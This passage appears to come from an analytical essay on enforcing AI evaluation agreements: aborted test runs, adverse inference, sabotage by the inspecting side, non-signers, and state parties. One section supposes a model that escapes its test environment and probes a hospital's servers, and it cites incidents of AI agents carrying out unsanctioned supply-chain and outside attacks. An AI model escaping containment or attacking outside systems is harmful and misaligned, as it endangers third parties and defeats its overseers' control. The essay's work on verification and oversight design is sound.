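Birch might have arranged the power cut, but it would gain little because the same model will be given the same test a few days later. To avoid a score, Birch would have to disrupt three runs, each on a machine with a different owner. Even if nobody could prove that it had, it would have to switch its model off after ten days. By the eighteenth day it would have lost $80 million, the same as its expected loss from taking the test. The rule deters faked power cuts well, provided that ten more days of using the model aren't worth more than $80 million.

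### A stop in the last hour

In the 72nd hour, a command from Birch's account shuts the enclave down. Birch says that an employee made a mistake. An accident equally likely at any time in the three days would have only a 1.4% chance of falling in the last hour, but the account log matters more than the timing because it shows which account sent the command.

Cryptographers call a computation fair if a party can abort only before it learns the output, as defined in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021). Clause 7 is meant to achieve this by sending the score to the panel first, but Birch may still have predicted a bad score from its private tests.

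That is why clause 3 calls for the sealed file. Suppose the file shows a score of 61, and models over the threshold are eight times as likely as others to have a file that bad. The chance that the model is over the threshold then rises from 10% to 47%. Suppose Birch also refuses both reruns without giving a reason, and companies over the threshold are 25 times as likely to do this as compliant companies with an equally bad file. The chance then rises to 96%, and the panel may draw the adverse inference. If the late stop were the only evidence, the panel could record only a breach of the access duty.

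Birch could put a false score in the file. The panel could make that riskier by requiring a named engineer to sign the file, since the engineer might later reveal the lie. A company that files a good score and then stops the run would also need to explain why it stopped.

Deterrence is weaker here than after a power cut. Birch saves no money by stopping, because the charge for an informed stop equals the penalty for failing and it must switch the model off either way. But stopping keeps the score secret, and a company about to sell shares might pay $100 million for that. Stopping also avoids an outright finding that the model is over the threshold, unless the other evidence is strong.

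### A model that reaches outside systems

Thirty hours into the run, the model escapes its test environment and starts probing a hospital's servers. Birch stops the run at once and tells the panel. This is a permitted stop, so Birch has not breached its access duty, but it must switch the model off immediately.

Experienced evaluators have faced this problem. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had sanctioned. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they rely on.)

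The panel should first examine what the model did, then consider what the stop implies. The agreement bans models that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, so if the records show the model doing that, the panel has direct evidence and needs no adverse inference. A much weaker model could also reach an outside server by accident if the test was badly isolated, and the panel should be able to distinguish the two cases from the records.

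Alder and Birch need to agree in advance which records the panel will see. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. The panel could judge the threshold without that information but might need it to decide whether a rerun would be safe.

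Birch gains nothing by provoking such a halt, because the model shuts down at once and the records may prove the violation. The danger is that a compliant Birch might let a harmful run continue, because stopping costs it $10 million a day until a rerun finishes. The rule therefore imposes no charge for the stop, and Birch can shorten the shutdown by fixing the isolation quickly. Companies worried about hesitation could also let the panel, which has no money at stake, stop the run.

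### A developer that never joins

If Birch never signs, none of the clauses applies, so the rule cannot directly deter Birch from refusing to sign. Birch has no duty to breach, and Alder cannot even record "no result", because no test was due.

Harsh terms keep compliant developers out of the agreement, which also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the developers outside it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers have models over the threshold and 95 of them stay out. If harsh terms also keep out 30% of the 900 compliant developers, a developer outside the agreement has a 26% chance of being over the threshold. If milder terms keep out only 5% of the compliant developers, the chance is 68%. A drafter should therefore be reluctant to give up the ten days' grace, which saves a compliant member almost $14 million a year.

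Members can discourage developers from staying out by reserving benefits for each other, such as joint projects or access to chips. Customers might insist on a recent pass. National law can bind a developer that signs nothing. MINT Research describes an Illinois law that will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028. But such a law can't compel a developer whose own government protects it.

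### A stop meant to discredit the other side

Alder might itself stop the test if it expects Birch's model to pass, because it may prefer an unexplained stop that worries Birch's customers and allies.

Even a small risk of sabotage greatly weakens the evidence. In the rerun table, a company without a result after three attempts had a 99% chance of being over the threshold. If Alder secretly ruined all three runs in 5% of tests, that figure would fall to 69%, and Birch could reasonably say that Alder might have ruined the runs. If Alder sincerely wants to catch violations, it should therefore want to be unable to stop a run without leaving a trace.

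Some cryptographic protocols solve this problem by identifying a cheating party. In the version defined in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010), honest parties whose computation stops receive a message that names one. Enclaves don't guarantee this when somebody cuts the power. The nearest practical substitute is to keep the machines out of both companies' control. The panel could rent them from a company that neither side controls and keep their location secret until the run is over. It should also require two people to approve any shutdown command.

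The agreement should also cover publicity, because Alder could do most of the damage with a press release on the first evening, before the panel had read the logs. Either company should be free to announce that a run ended without a result, but any claim about who caused that should count as a breach until the panel has ruled.

### If the parties are states

If Alder and Birch were governments, a deposit of $100 million would mean little to them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects states to retaliate against a state that fails to comply and to prove its compliance, probably by ceasing to verify and comply themselves. That penalty is severe, but it also hurts the states that impose it, so a violator may doubt that they would impose it over one missing test. The graded outcomes give governments smaller steps they would be more likely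 to take.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several of these steps. The inspecting state could temporarily sample more data centres, chips or workloads in the area under suspicion, or ask for a test that releases more information than usual. The two states could also set up a commission to settle ambiguities before they become accusations. A state could accept closer sampling without admitting fault, whereas paying a fine might look like a confession.

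States also have spies and satellites, and under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each run their own verification using their intelligence services, alongside the joint technical body. That lowers the penalty needed to deter a refusal, but a government may be unwilling to show a panel its best evidence because that could expose a source. It might then be certain of a violation that the panel could not find proven.

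The panel may be hard to assemble. If it excluded Americans and Chinese, as the chemical convention's rule on inspectors would, it would lose many of the people who know how the most advanced models work. Neither government is likely to let outsiders decide whether it must switch off a military model. A joint commission with equal votes is more realistic, though it could deadlock at every grade above "no result". A missing result should therefore automatically trigger the shutdown after ten days.

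Finally, states often answer an accusation with one of their own. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes, Russia alleged American non-compliance when it suspended New START. If two governments each owe the other a test, both could easily stop and each blame the other for stopping first. They should run the tests at the same time and each receive a copy of the same signed log, so that neither can later dispute the order of events.
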